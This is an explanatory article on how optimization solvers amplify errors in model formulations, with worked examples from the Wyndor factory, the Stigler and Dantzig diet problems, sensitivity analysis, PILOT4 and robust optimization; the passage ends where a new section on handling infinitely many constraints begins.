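# How operations research guards against solvers exploiting errors in model formulation

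## How an optimizer finds the errors in its own model

Operations research, which took shape in the 1940s, uses mathematics to plan the work of organizations, such as what a factory makes, which routes trucks drive, and how much power each generator supplies. Optimization is one of its main tools. An analyst writes a mathematical model of the operation, called the formulation, and a program called a solver searches for the best-scoring plan that the formulation allows. George Dantzig's simplex method of 1947 made this practical for large problems, and some models today include millions of decisions.

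A solver returns the plan that scores best in the model. How well that plan works in the factory depends on how closely the model matches the factory, and no model matches completely. Mistakes in the model do more harm in optimization than in ordinary calculation, because a search for the highest score tends to end up wherever a mistake has made the score too high or the constraints too loose.

### A factory with two products

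A textbook chapter, McGraw Hill's *Solution Concepts for Linear Programming*, uses an example small enough to solve with a pencil. The Wyndor Glass Company makes doors and windows, and earns $300 on each door and $500 on each window. A door takes one hour in Plant 1, which has 4 hours available. A window takes two hours in Plant 2, which has 12. Both products pass through Plant 3, where a door takes three hours, a window takes two, and 18 hours are available. With D doors and W windows, the formulation is:

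```
maximize     300D + 500W
subject to   D ≤ 4
             2W ≤ 12
             3D + 2W ≤ 18
             D ≥ 0,  W ≥ 0
```

D and W are the decision variables, the quantities the solver sets. The profit line is the objective, and each inequality below it is a constraint. A plan that meets every constraint is feasible, and a feasible plan is optimal if no other feasible plan earns more profit. Since the objective and the constraints only multiply the variables by constants and add up the results, the model is a linear program.

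On a graph, the feasible plans fill a five-sided region whose corners, written as (doors, windows), are (0, 0), (0, 6), (2, 6), (4, 3) and (4, 0). The optimum lies at a corner. No interior plan can be the best, because a small move in any direction is still feasible and some of those moves raise profit. Along an edge, profit changes at a constant rate, so moving toward at least one end, which is a corner, does not lower profit. Checking the five corners is therefore enough. Their profits, in the order above, are $0, $3,000, $3,600, $2,700 and $1,200, so the best plan is two doors and six windows.

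Linear programs are convex problems, a larger and well-behaved class. A set of plans is convex if the straight line between any two of them stays inside the set. A cost function is convex if its value partway along such a line is never more than the weighted average of its values at the two ends. A problem is convex if it minimizes a convex cost over a convex set (maximizing profit counts as minimizing its negative).

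Boyd and Vandenberghe prove in *Convex Optimization* that a local optimum of a convex problem, meaning a feasible plan that no nearby feasible plan beats, is also globally optimal. If a better feasible plan existed far away, a short step in a straight line toward it would give a new plan near the original. The new plan would be feasible because the set of feasible plans is convex. It would also have a lower objective value than the original, because its value is at most a weighted average of the original value and a lower one. The original would therefore not be a local optimum, which contradicts the assumption.

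On a convex problem, a solver can stop once no small change improves the solution, because any local optimum is also a global one. Boyd and Vandenberghe note that on nonconvex problems, local methods don't show how far their solution is from the best one, and the worst-case running time of global methods grows exponentially with problem size. But even a global optimum is optimal only for the model as written. If an error in the model makes the wrong plan rank first, a solver that reliably finds the optimum will find that plan.

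### One mistyped number

Suppose someone at Wyndor types 0.3 instead of 3 for the hours a door needs in Plant 3. The third constraint becomes 0.3D + 2W ≤ 18, which no longer rules out any combination of doors and windows that Plants 1 and 2 can make. The feasible region gains a new corner at four doors and six windows.

| Doors, windows | Profit | Plant 3 hours, as mistyped | Plant 3 hours, in reality |
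|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 6 | $3,000 | 12.0 | 12 |
| 2, 6 | $3,600 | 12.6 | 18 |
| 4, 3 | $2,700 | 7.2 | 18 |
| 4, 0 | $1,200 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 4, 6 | $4,200 | 13.2 | 24 |

The solver now returns four doors and six windows, which needs 24 hours in a plant that has 18. The old plan of two doors and six windows is still feasible in the mistyped model, but the impossible plan scores $600 more. One response to such errors is robust optimization, which requires a plan to stay feasible across a range of data values.

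An error in the other direction, typing 30 instead of 3, makes the optimal plan six windows and a fifth of a door, for $3,060. The factory can carry out this plan, so the only harm is that it earns $540 less than it could have.

Errors in the objective have similarly lopsided effects. If the profit on a door is entered as $3,000, the optimum moves to four doors and three windows, with a stated profit of $13,500 and a real one of $2,700. If it is entered as $30, the plan does not change. The optimizer is more likely to select options whose value is overstated than those whose value is understated, which causes the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to turn out worse than its estimate.

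A small change in an input can also make the optimum jump to a very different plan. The best plan is still two doors and six windows at $749 a door, but it is four doors and three windows at $751. Brown and Rosenthal (2008) write in *Optimization Tradecraft*, a collection of lessons from hundreds of consulting projects, that optimization has a deserved reputation for "amplifying small changes in inputs into breathtaking changes in advice."

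The mistyped model allows every plan with up to four doors and up to six windows, a rectangle of area 24 on the graph. Plant 3 cannot handle the plans in one corner of that rectangle, a triangle of area 3. A plan picked at random from the rectangle is therefore workable seven times in eight, but the solver always chooses four doors and six windows, the point in the triangle farthest from the workable plans.

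With more decisions, the contrast becomes extreme. Take ten profitable products, each made in any amount from zero to one full batch, and suppose the analyst forgets a rule limiting the total to nine batches. Plans that break the forgotten rule make up one part in 3,628,800 (1/10!) of the plans the model allows. Someone could test random plans for years without finding the error. The optimal plan is ten full batches, so the solver's first run produces a plan that breaks the rule.

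Engineers often say that the solver "exploits" the error, and another textbook chapter, Cambridge University Press' *Numerical Models and Solvers* (2022), uses the word in the same way. The word describes the result of a search. A solver has no intent, and its procedure doesn't detect that a number is wrong. On the correct Wyndor model, the simplex method starts at zero output, moves to six windows, and then adds doors until it meets the Plant 3 limit at two doors. On the mistyped model it performs the same arithmetic, meets no limit at two, and continues to four. Boyd and Vandenberghe sum up the appeal of optimization as "say what you want, not how to get it". The drawback is that the solver has only the written statement to work from.

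### Five kinds of error

In *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), operations research specialists catalogued 83 types of formulation error. Five broader categories are more useful for choosing a safeguard: a missing constraint, an inaccurate number, a loophole in how a rule is written, an objective that omits something valued, and a learned function that is inaccurate away from its training data.

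Modelers omit constraints mostly because they take them for granted. An engineer who wants a car with less drag might compare a dozen sensible designs and choose the best. All of them have room for passengers, so the engineer never needs to write that requirement down. But an optimizer given the same drag calculation might flatten the car to zero height, according to a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, because no constraint requires room for passengers.

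Inaccurate numbers include typing slips, bad estimates and mixed-up units. *A Note on Fixing Misbehaving Mathematical Programs* (McCarl 1998) deliberately enters the corn yield for Farm 2 in a two-farm model as pounds per acre instead of bushels, so the figure is 7,168 rather than 128. The optimal plan is then to rent 700 extra acres and plant all 800 acres of Farm 2 with corn, for a calculated profit of about $12.9 million. Brown and Rosenthal recommend checking for such errors with simple division, for example by working out how many cars a carmaker could build with all the steel the world produces in a year. An answer of 2.1, or of 10 trillion, means that a number is wrong somewhere.

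A loophole is harder to spot, because the rule is in the model and the plan obeys it. Li and colleagues give the example of a requirement for "exactly two" that becomes "at most two" in the mathematical model. Suppose the rule sets the number of nurses on a night shift and the objective is to minimize wages. A roster with no nurses satisfies the rule as written and costs the least. A planner who knew the rule's purpose would schedule two nurses despite the wording, but a solver uses only the inequality.

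The objective can also omit something people care about, even when every number and constraint is correct. The solver will then give up any amount of it for the smallest gain in the objective. At a profit of $200 per window, Wyndor earns $1,800 from either two doors and six windows or four doors and three windows. McGraw Hill's chapter notes that managers may welcome such a tie because they can choose on grounds outside the model, such as the needs of an important customer. At $201 per window, the first plan earns $3 more. If the important customer had ordered four doors, the solver would still choose the plan that makes only two, because the objective doesn't include the customer's goodwill.

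The remaining kind arises in a learned objective, where a statistical model fitted to data, rather than a handwritten formula, supplies the objective or a constraint. Such a model can be accurate over the range of its data and badly wrong outside it. Suppose that x bags of fertilizer raise a crop's yield by 10x − x², and that a farm's records cover only zero to one bag. The straight line 9x fits those records to within a quarter of a unit. If the farm allows up to ten bags, the solver picks ten, for a predicted gain of 90 but a real gain of zero.

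The obvious remedy is to cap the plan at one bag. *Role of a modelling error an optimization problem*, a short teaching note from the University of Utah, argues against such arbitrary caps and in favour of improving the model. The fertilizer example supports this, since the cap yields 9 while the true optimum of five bags yields 25. But improving the model requires data on using more than one bag, and until someone collects it, the cap at least prevents the plan that gains nothing.

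Learned objectives are important for planning agents, which are AI systems that choose sequences of actions by their predicted score. Many current agents are language models running in a loop. *VReAct* (2026) describes this design as one in which the model receives a goal and calls tools until its own output indicates that the task is finished. When a learned function supplies the score, an agent's search can move outside the range of the data used to fit that function, as the fertilizer plan did.

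### Errors that the answer does not reveal

If a model's constraints contradict each other, or if nothing limits profit, the solver reports that there is no optimal plan. McCarl calls these the easy cases. In the harder ones, the solver labels an unrealistic plan "optimal", and finding the fault always requires someone with prior expectations about what a reasonable plan looks like. Most people would notice a profit of $12.9 million from two farms, but many errors don't produce such a conspicuous result.

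If a modeler omits the Plant 1 limit of four doors from the Wyndor model, for instance, the optimal plan is still two doors and six windows, with a profit of $3,600, because that plan is already within the limit. Anyone checking the answer would accept the model as correct. But if the profit on a door then rises to $800, the optimal plan becomes six doors and no windows, which is two more doors than Plant 1 can make.

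Dormant errors of this kind have become a practical concern because language models now write many formulations from plain descriptions of problems. The usual test compares the optimal value with a reference answer, and the formulation without Plant 1 would pass it. Li and colleagues had experts label 6,292 outputs from language models. Among the outputs with the right optimal value, up to 31.1% still contained structural errors, depending on the language model.

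Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, test formulations without a reference answer. They change the data and check that the optimal value moves in the right direction. Extra capacity, for example, should never lower profit. A failed test proves that the formulation is wrong. Their tests raised no false alarms on 326 correct models and caught 56.1% of core formulation errors. Li and Hai also show that a wrong formulation can pass, because the tests can't detect an error in a constraint that never limits the plan in any test run.

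Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, compare the written mathematics with the solver code by checking whether both allow the same plans and rank them the same way. Across 3,034 problems and six sizes of language model, the two matched in only 43.2% of outputs, and automatic repair raised that to 88.2%. The mathematics and the code can match and still be wrong, because both can omit the same requirement. Zhang and colleagues therefore also check them against the original description where they can translate it into logic. This catches requirements that are in the description but missing from the mathematics and code, but not requirements that the description itself leaves out.

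## The diet problem: missing limits and sensitivity analysis

In 1945 the economist George Stigler worked out how little a person could spend on food and still meet the nutritional standards of the day. He had prices for 77 foods from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The National Research Council had published recommended daily amounts of nine things: calories, protein, calcium, iron and five vitamins. Let x1 be the amount of food 1 in the diet, c1 its price, ai1 the amount of nutrient i in one unit of it, and bi the requirement for that nutrient. The problem is then:

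```
minimize     c1·x1 + c2·x2 + ... + c77·x77
subject to   ai1·x1 + ai2·x2 + ... + ai77·x77 ≥ bi   for each nutrient i from 1 to 9
             x1, x2, ..., x77 ≥ 0
```

This is a linear program, but the simplex method was still two years away, and Stigler knew of no direct way to find the minimum. According to his account, quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist, he looked for mixtures of foods that were better than some other food in every respect, eliminated the inferior food, and experimented with the few that remained. His diet cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices.

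Dantzig (1990) recalls in *The Diet Problem* that Stigler's data became the first large test of the simplex method. In the fall of 1947, nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 person-days finding the true minimum cost, $39.69, which was 24 cents less than Stigler's diet. According to *Stigler's diet problem* (Gass and Harris, 2001), both diets contain wheat flour, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans, but the optimal one replaces Stigler's evaporated milk with beef liver.

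A diet of five foods out of 77 is typical of such a model. An optimal plan lies at a corner of the feasible region, and with 77 variables a corner is a point where at least 77 of the constraints hold exactly. Only nine of those can be nutrient requirements, so at least 68 must set a food's quantity to zero. The solver can therefore always find a cheapest diet with nine foods or fewer, however many are on sale. Wallingford and Masters (2025), in *Least-cost diets to teach optimization and consumer behavior*, note that early versions often had only minimums, and so gave a few foods in extreme quantities. Their version has 60 foods, 21 minimums and 16 maximums, and its cheapest diet for a woman contains 11 foods.

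Stigler knew what his model left out. He wrote that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone", and he explained why the low-cost diets of professional dieticians cost two or three times as much: they took account of taste, variety and the prestige of foods. (Some later food aid models include a measure of palatability learned from data.)

### Dantzig's own diet

In the early 1950s Dantzig moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and his doctor advised him to lose weight. He decided to let RAND's IBM 701 computer plan his meals. Cost no longer mattered to him. He thought the trouble with diets was hunger, so he had the computer maximize fullness, which he measured as the weight of the food minus the weight of the water in it. Calories had to stay under 1,500 a day, and the data covered more than 500 foods.

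The first menu was odd but conceivable, apart from 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig's data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with a water content of zero, so all of its weight counted as filling. He decided that vinegar wasn't a food and removed it. *Optimized Diet*, a textbook chapter, gives the amount as "several liters" rather than 500 gallons (about 1,900 liters).

The next day's menu called for 200 bouillon cubes, this time because of a missing constraint. The nutritional requirements set no upper limit on salt, which suited the objective because it has weight but no water or calories. Dantzig tried four cubes in a cup of hot water for breakfast and had to spit it out. When he asked his doctor why the requirements had no limit on salt, the doctor said that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped bouillon at three cubes a day, and he describes this as the origin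 of upper bounds on variables in linear programming.

The next menu included two pounds of bran a day. His wife, Anne, doubted that he would make it to the hospital, so he capped bran as well. The menu after that was almost identical, but two pounds of blackstrap molasses replaced the bran, apparently because their nutritional contents were similar. Anne then used the good ideas from the menus to write her own diet and put him on it, and he lost 22 pounds.

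Each repair dealt with one food without fixing the underlying cause. Removing vinegar did not fix any other food whose water content was wrong. The cap on bouillon limited one source of salt rather than total salt, and the cap on bran made the solver switch to the next most similar food. With 500 foods in the data, the repairs could have gone on for a long time.

Patching was still a reasonable method here because mistakes were easy to spot and did little harm. A menu is short enough to read over the telephone, and anyone can reject 500 gallons of vinegar without training in nutrition. Most importantly, Dantzig and his wife saw each menu before anyone had to eat it, so the worst consequence was a mouthful of brine. Patching is less reliable for a production plan with a hundred thousand entries, because an absurd quantity can go unnoticed.

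### Shadow prices in a small diet

Sensitivity analysis lets a modeler examine a plan without reading every entry. It shows how the optimal value and the plan change when the data change. The simplex method produces much of this information as a by-product, and most commercial packages include it in their standard output, according to *Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming*.

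An online tutorial, the NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem*, has an example small enough to work by hand. The diet must supply 2,000 to 2,250 calories and 5,000 to 50,000 units of vitamin A from three foods:

| Food | Cost per serving | Vitamin A | Calories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 18¢ | 107 | 72 |
| Milk | 23¢ | 500 | 121 |
| Bread | 5¢ | 0 | 65 |

The tutorial also limits each food to ten servings. If the modeler forgets this limit, the optimal diet is 10 servings of milk, 12.15 of bread and no corn, for $2.91, because milk is the cheapest source of vitamin A and bread is the cheapest source of calories.

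A shadow price is the change in the optimal value per unit of change in a constraint's limit. If the calorie minimum rises by 65, the diet needs one more serving of bread, so 100 extra calories cost 7.7 cents. If the vitamin A minimum rises by 500, the diet needs another serving of milk, which costs 23 cents. The milk also provides 121 calories, which replace 9.3 cents' worth of bread, so the net cost is 13.7 cents, or 27.4 cents per 1,000 units of vitamin A.

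Corn isn't in the plan, and its reduced cost is how far its price must fall before it enters. At the shadow prices, the calories in a serving of corn are worth 5.5 cents and the vitamin A 2.9 cents, about 8.5 cents in total. A serving costs 18 cents, so corn's reduced cost is about 9.5 cents.

These figures hold only over certain ranges. The shadow price of vitamin A is valid until the minimum requirement reaches about 8,260 units, where milk alone supplies the 2,000 calories and there is no bread left to replace. The plan stays the same for any milk price between 9.3 and 67.5 cents. That range is wide mainly because the model has so few alternatives to milk. In the 60-food model of Wallingford and Masters, raising the price of fat-free milk from 30 to 60 cents causes whole milk to replace it entirely in the woman's diet, and the daily cost rises by one cent.

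### Tracing an error through its prices

Shadow prices can help an analyst find a wrong number in the data. AIMMS (2018), a modeling guide from a software company, advises particular care with inexact data where a shadow price is large compared with the others, because the solution may be overly sensitive to that data.

McCarl applies this to the two-farm model with its corn yield in pounds instead of bushels. The optimal plan raises no cattle on Farm 2, where their reduced cost is $8,055 a head. Normal returns would be $150 to $200, so something is wrong. At the shadow prices, an animal earns $153 and uses $88 worth of corn, $40 worth of hay and $8,080 worth of land. The reduced cost is so high because the animal needs half an acre, and the model values land at $16,160 an acre.

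The next step is to find out why an acre is so valuable. The land is planted with corn, which costs $240 an acre to grow and brings in about $16,400. At an ordinary price of $2.29 a bushel, that revenue requires a yield of more than 7,000 bushels an acre, which is the mistyped number. Finding it took two rounds of arithmetic, starting from cattle, which the plan doesn't include. But the $8,055 looks wrong only when compared with the $150 to $200.

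### A limit that nobody wrote

A constraint that is missing from the model has no shadow price. The output for the three-food diet has lines for vitamin A and calories, but none for the ten-serving limit that the modeler forgot. For the same reason, Dantzig could not have learned from shadow prices that his model needed a limit on salt.

The omission also distorts the prices that the solver does report. Here is the same diet with and without the limit:

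| | Without the limit | At most 10 servings of each |
|---|---|---|
| Corn, milk, bread (servings) | 0, 10, 12.15 | 1.94, 10, 10 |
| Cost | $2.91 | $3.15 |
| Shadow price of 100 calories | 7.7¢ | 25¢ |
| Shadow price of 1,000 units of vitamin A | 27.4¢ | 0 |

With the limit in place, extra calories have to come from corn and cost more than three times as much. The vitamin A requirement no longer adds to the cost, because the diet already exceeds it, with 5,208 units. An analyst using the incomplete model would conclude that this requirement accounts for almost half of the cost and might spend time trying to lower the requirement, although in the complete model a small reduction saves nothing.

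Even when every constraint is present, a shadow price can be ambiguous. Suppose the modeler caps milk at 10 servings but leaves bread uncapped. The optimal diet is again 10 servings of milk and 12.15 of bread, which puts milk exactly at its cap and vitamin A exactly at its minimum. Lowering the vitamin A minimum saves 27.4 cents per 1,000 units, as before, but raising it costs $1.16 per 1,000 units because the extra vitamin A can come only from corn. A solver that prints a single shadow price gives one of these figures, or something in between, without indicating which. This situation is called degeneracy, and *The difference between the managerial and mathematical interpretation of sensitivity analysis results* (2000) shows that the standard output then doesn't answer managers' questions satisfactorily.

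### Solving the model again

Brown and Rosenthal title one part of their advice "Classical Sensitivity Analysis Is Bunk". Their main complaint is that shadow prices and ranges are little help in predicting how a solution will respond when all the inputs change, as they do in practice. They recommend parametric analysis, which means changing the inputs and re-solving the model as many times as necessary.

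The serving limit in the three-food diet shows the difference. At a limit of ten, the shadow prices are 7.25 cents for the cap on milk and 11.25 cents for the cap on bread, so they predict that changing both by one serving will change the cost by 18.5 cents. Solving again gives different answers:

| Limit on each food | Cost predicted from shadow prices | Cost after solving again |
|---|---|---|
| 12 servings | $2.780 | $2.919 |
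| 11 servings | $2.965 | $2.993 |
| 10 servings | $3.150 | $3.150 |
| 9 servings | $3.335 | $3.353 |
| 8 servings | $3.520 | No feasible diet |

The prediction fails at a limit of 11 because the diet has no corn left to replace. At a limit of eight, even the maximum amount of every food supplies only 4,856 units of vitamin A, too little to meet the requirement, but the shadow prices imply only a slightly more expensive diet.

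Solving again can also expose a missing constraint. In the Wyndor model without its Plant 1 limit, the textbook range shows only that the plan stays the same until the profit on a door reaches $750, but a run at $800 produces the impossible plan with six doors. As with Li and Hai's tests, this works only if the missing limit matters in at least one run.

Textbook sensitivity analysis dates from a time when solving a model again took a lot of work. Stigler's diet took 120 person-days to solve, so any extra information from the same calculation was welcome. An IBM 701 solved the problem in 12 minutes in 1953, and by 2000 a standard PC needed less than a second, according to INFORMS's *UPDATED STUDY SHOWS BASELINE ANNUAL DIET COSTS LESS FOR WOMEN THAN MEN* (2000). Brown and Rosenthal estimate that better software alone made solvers at least 10,000 times faster in the 15 years before they wrote.

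There is still a good case for the older method. One run gives a shadow price for every constraint, whereas testing 10,000 constraints one at a time takes 10,000 runs, and testing them in pairs takes about 50 million. Shadow prices help an analyst decide which of those runs are worth doing. In any linear program that minimizes cost, the cost they predict after any change in the limits is also never higher than the real one, as the table illustrates. When limits loosen, the solver makes the most valuable substitutions first, so further loosening saves less. When they tighten, it makes the cheapest adjustments first, so further tightening costs more. If the predicted cost is already too high, there is no need to solve again.

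Brown and Rosenthal still teach the method because it shows how restrictions influence a plan. They also tell analysts to write out the dual, the companion linear program whose variables are the shadow prices, and to explain its meaning in words. If an analyst can't do this, the two consider the original model unready for use. So they object mostly to reading the numbers off a printout as forecasts, and their objection doesn't apply to McCarl's use of those numbers to find a typing error.

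### A bound on every decision

Another of Brown and Rosenthal's rules is to set a lower and an upper bound on every decision variable. No real quantity is unlimited, and working out a sensible maximum forces the analyst to think about each one. A solver can calculate bounds from the other constraints, but it can't detect when those bounds come from bad data.

An analyst can calculate bounds by hand, for example by dividing the world's steel supply by the steel needed for one car to find how many cars could be made. A ridiculous answer may mean that a number is wrong or that a constraint is unnecessary. If there really is enough steel for trillions of cars, steel will never limit production, and the analyst can delete the constraint.

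The same division would have caught Dantzig's vinegar before the first menu. A plan with 500 gallons of vinegar fits under 1,500 calories only if the data list vinegar at three calories a gallon or less, and dividing 1,500 by that figure yields at least 500 gallons. The two hundred bouillon cubes would also have stood out. The two pounds of bran would have been harder to catch, because that is only a few times more than a person might reasonably eat, and recognizing the danger took some knowledge of digestion.

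Bounds also help because a linear model assumes that effects stay proportional. Dantzig's objective treated the two-hundredth bouillon cube as just as filling as the first. Brown and Rosenthal point out that almost any smooth relationship looks linear over a small enough range, so tight bounds keep the plan within a range where the assumption is roughly true.

A deliberately unrealistic bound can help with debugging. When a model has no limit on profit, McCarl caps every profitable activity at a huge value, such as a million units, and solves again. The activities that reach enormous values show where the fault lies. In one version of the farm model, these are cattle feeding, crop growing and land rental on Farm 1. Checking them reveals a cattle price in cents instead of dollars and a missing limit on rented land.

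Adding realistic bounds can create the opposite problem, a model with no feasible plan. In *Diet lecture*, Dominguez Velad starts with eight kinds of precooked dinner and weekly requirements for four vitamins. The cheapest plan is 46⅔ packages of macaroni and cheese, for $88.20. He then requires between two and ten packages of each dinner, sets a range for calories, and limits sodium to 40,000 milligrams a week. No plan meets all these conditions. The solver's last attempt has too little vitamin B2 and has reached the sodium limit. He raises that limit to 50,000 milligrams, and the solver finds a diet for $118.06. The new limit allows about 7,100 milligrams of sodium a day, whereas Wallingford and Masters use the daily limit of 2,300 milligrams that the US National Academies set in 2019.

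## The PILOT4 linear program: small data errors and robust optimization

The corn yield in McCarl's farm model was 56 times too large, which made the results absurd enough to investigate. Most data errors are far smaller. Yields, processing times and chemical contents come from measurements and forecasts, and may be off by one percent or a tenth of one percent. Modelers have traditionally ignored errors this small, hoping they would make the plan only slightly wrong.

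*Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) tested this hope on 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public collection of problems, mostly from real applications, that developers use to compare solvers. PILOT4, which has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints, did worst.

### A small difference between large numbers

Constraint 372 of PILOT4 requires a weighted sum of 28 variables to be at least 23.387405. Only eight of those variables are above zero in the nominal solution, which is the plan that is optimal if every number in the model is exactly right. Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski (2009), in *Robust Optimization*, list their values, from which the rest of this table follows:

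| Variable | Coefficient | Value in the plan | Product | Effect of a 0.1% error in the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x827 | −8.598819 | 6,240.49 | −53,660.8 | 53.7 |
| x870 | −1.712592 | 14,250.00 | −24,404.4 | 24.4 |
| x871 | −0.401597 | 25,910.01 | −10,405.4 | 10.4 |
| x828 | −1.88789 | 3,624.61 | −6,842.9 | 6.8 |
| x849 | −0.031883 | 174,397.04 | −5,560.3 | 5.6 |
| x826 | −15.79081 | 255.61 | −4,036.3 | 4.0 |
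| x829 | −1.362417 | 18.20 | −24.8 | 0.02 |
| x880 | 1 | 104,958.32 | 104,958.3 | none (exact) |

The seven negative products add up to about −104,935, and x880 contributes 104,958, which leaves just the required minimum of 23.4. The coefficient of x880 is 1, which is probably exact because a 1 usually reflects the structure of a model. The other seven coefficients look like measured or forecast quantities, and Ben-Tal and colleagues doubt that anyone knows such quantities to more than three or four digits.

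If all seven are really 0.1% larger in size, the sum falls by 104.9, to about −81.5, which leaves a shortfall of about 450% of the requirement. (An earlier survey, *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002), gives the 450% figure for errors of 0.01%, but errors of that size would produce a shortfall of 45%.) Even rounding 8.598819 to 8.6 alone leaves the sum short by 7.4, almost a third of the requirement.

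The seven errors are unlikely to all point in the harmful direction, so Ben-Tal and colleagues also tested random errors. They drew 1,000 sets of independent errors, each uniformly distributed between −0.1% and +0.1%. The plan violated the constraint in half of the draws, and the shortfall exceeded 150% of the requirement in 18% of all draws. They report a mean violation of 125%, which is consistent with an average over only the draws that violated the constraint. The average over all draws is about 63%.

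The failure rate is one half because the plan satisfies constraint 372 with no slack, so any net error in the wrong direction violates it. At any corner of the feasible region, several constraints have no slack. If ten constraints have no slack and their errors are independent and symmetric, the plan has a 1 in 1,024 chance of satisfying all ten.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski tested the full set of 90 problems with random errors of 0.01%, a tenth of the level in the tests on constraint 372. They varied all coefficients except those in equality constraints and simple fractions with denominators of at most 100. In 13 of the problems, the nominal solution violated some constraint by more than 50% of its limit. In six of those the violation exceeded 100%, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000%. The PILOT4 violation must be in a constraint other than 372, because errors of 0.01% can leave constraint 372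 short by at most 45%.

The other 77 problems passed, so small errors are often harmless. MOSEK's *Robust linear Optimization*, a manual for a commercial solver, repeats the finding and warns that sometimes no small adjustment will make the nominal solution feasible again.

Perfect data would not remove the problem either, because nobody can carry out a plan exactly. The solver's value for x849 is 174,397.0389573037, and no factory can control a quantity to sixteen digits. Exceeding a variable's planned value by 0.1% has the same effect on a constraint as making its coefficient 0.1% too large, even for x880, whose coefficient is exact.

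### Choosing a plan that works for a whole set of data

In robust optimization, the modeler specifies a set of data values, called the uncertainty set, and the solver looks for the best plan that is feasible for all of them. If the objective is also uncertain, the solver ranks plans by their worst objective value over the set.

Ben-Tal and colleagues illustrate this with a company that makes a drug from an active agent extracted from either of two raw materials. A kilogram of material I costs $100 and contains 0.01 grams of the agent, while a kilogram of material II costs $199.90 and contains 0.02 grams. A gram of agent therefore costs $10,000 from material I and $9,995 from material II, so the nominal solution is to buy only material II, for a profit of about $8,820.

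Suppose the agent content varies by up to 0.5% in material I and up to 2% in material II. If the company buys material II and gets 2% less agent than expected, it has to make 2% less of the drug, and its profit falls by about 21%. At the lowest possible agent contents, a gram of agent costs about $10,050 from material I and $10,199 from material II. Under the robust plan, the company therefore buys only material I, for a guaranteed profit of about $8,295.

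The robust plan's guaranteed profit is 6% below the profit predicted for the nominal solution. If the content of material II is equally likely to be 2% too high or 2% too low, the nominal solution earns on average 11% less than predicted, so the company would do better with the robust plan even if it cared only about average profit. The nominal solution uses material II because it is $5 a gram cheaper, a saving far smaller than the uncertainty in the cost.

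Soyster (1973) introduced the basic idea in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*. He let the numbers describing each activity, such as the hours a door needs in every plant, vary within a convex set, and showed that in some cases an ordinary linear program finds the best plan that is feasible for every value in those sets. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, point out that this amounts to giving every coefficient its worst value at once, which they call extremely conservative. According to Nemirovski's *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* (2012), other researchers ignored the idea for more than two decades. Interest revived around 1997, when he and Ben-Tal, and separately El Ghaoui and colleagues, began to use less conservative sets.

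### Three uncertainty sets for one constraint

Take a single constraint, a1·x1 + ... + an·xn ≤ b. Let aj be the recorded value of a coefficient and dj its largest possible error, so that the true value is aj + dj·zj for some zj between −1 and 1. The plan is safe if the constraint holds for every combination z = (z1, ..., zn) in a chosen set Z. That is the same as requiring it to hold for the worst combination:

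```
a1·x1 + ... + an·xn  +  max (d1·x1·z1 + ... + dn·xn·zn)  ≤  b
                      z in Z
```

This is the robust counterpart of the constraint. The maximum is a safety margin that depends on the plan, because an error in a coefficient matters more when the plan uses more of the corresponding variable. An error in coefficient j can add at most tj = dj·|xj| to the left side. Three common choices of Z then give simple formulas.

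In an **interval set**, each zj can take any value from −1 to 1, independently of the others. In the worst case, all the errors are harmful and at their largest, so the margin is t1 + ... + tn. Soyster's model gives the same result when the intervals are independent.

The **ellipsoidal set** requires the errors to satisfy z1² + ... + zn² ≤ Ω², where the modeler chooses the radius Ω. This allows one large error or many moderate ones, but not many large ones. The maximum of a linear function over a ball is the radius times the length of the coefficient vector, so the margin is Ω·√(t1² + ... + tn²).

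The **budgeted set**, from Bertsimas and Sim's *The Price of Robustness* (2001), keeps the intervals but limits the total error to a budget Γ (gamma): |z1| + ... + |zn| ≤ Γ. If Γ is a whole number, the worst case has Γ coefficients at their largest errors and the rest exactly right, so the margin is the sum of the Γ largest t's. A budget of zero gives the nominal problem, and a budget of n gives the interval set.

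The Plant 3 constraint in the Wyndor model, 3D + 2W ≤ 18, shows how the three compare. Suppose that the hours for a door and for a window may each be wrong by 10%, which is 0.3 and 0.2 hours:

| Uncertainty set | Plant 3 constraint | Doors, windows | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3D + 2W ≤ 18 | 2, 6 | $3,600 |
| Budget, Γ = 1 | 3D + 2W + max(0.3D, 0.2W) ≤ 18 | 1.60, 6 | $3,480 |
| Ellipsoid, Ω = 1 | 3D + 2W + √(0.09D² + 0.04W²) ≤ 18 | 1.57, 6 | $3,471 |
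| Interval | 3.3D + 2.2W ≤ 18 | 1.45, 6 | $3,436 |

The differences are small with two coefficients but grow as coefficients are added, because independent errors partly cancel. If a constraint has 100 uncertain coefficients and each can add at most one hour, the interval margin is 100 hours, while an ellipsoid with Ω = 3 needs only 30. If the errors are independent and symmetric, the chance of a violation is at most exp(−Ω²/2), about 1% for Ω = 3.

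Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's 2002 survey compares interval and ellipsoidal sets on the design of an antenna with 40 rings. The solver chooses a weight for each ring so that the signal is close to 1 in the intended directions and as weak as possible elsewhere. Without errors in the weights, the nominal design has a stray signal of 0.018. When the weights had random errors of up to 0.1%, the stray signal in 100 trials was between 97 and 536, thousands of times larger.

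The interval design has a stray signal of 0.110 and the ellipsoidal design 0.065, and errors of 0.1% barely change either figure. Even with errors of 2%, twenty times the level the designs allow for, the largest values in 100 trials were 0.115 and 0.071. The ellipsoidal design therefore gave a much weaker stray signal and was about as reliable as the interval design.

### Turning infinitely many constraints into a few

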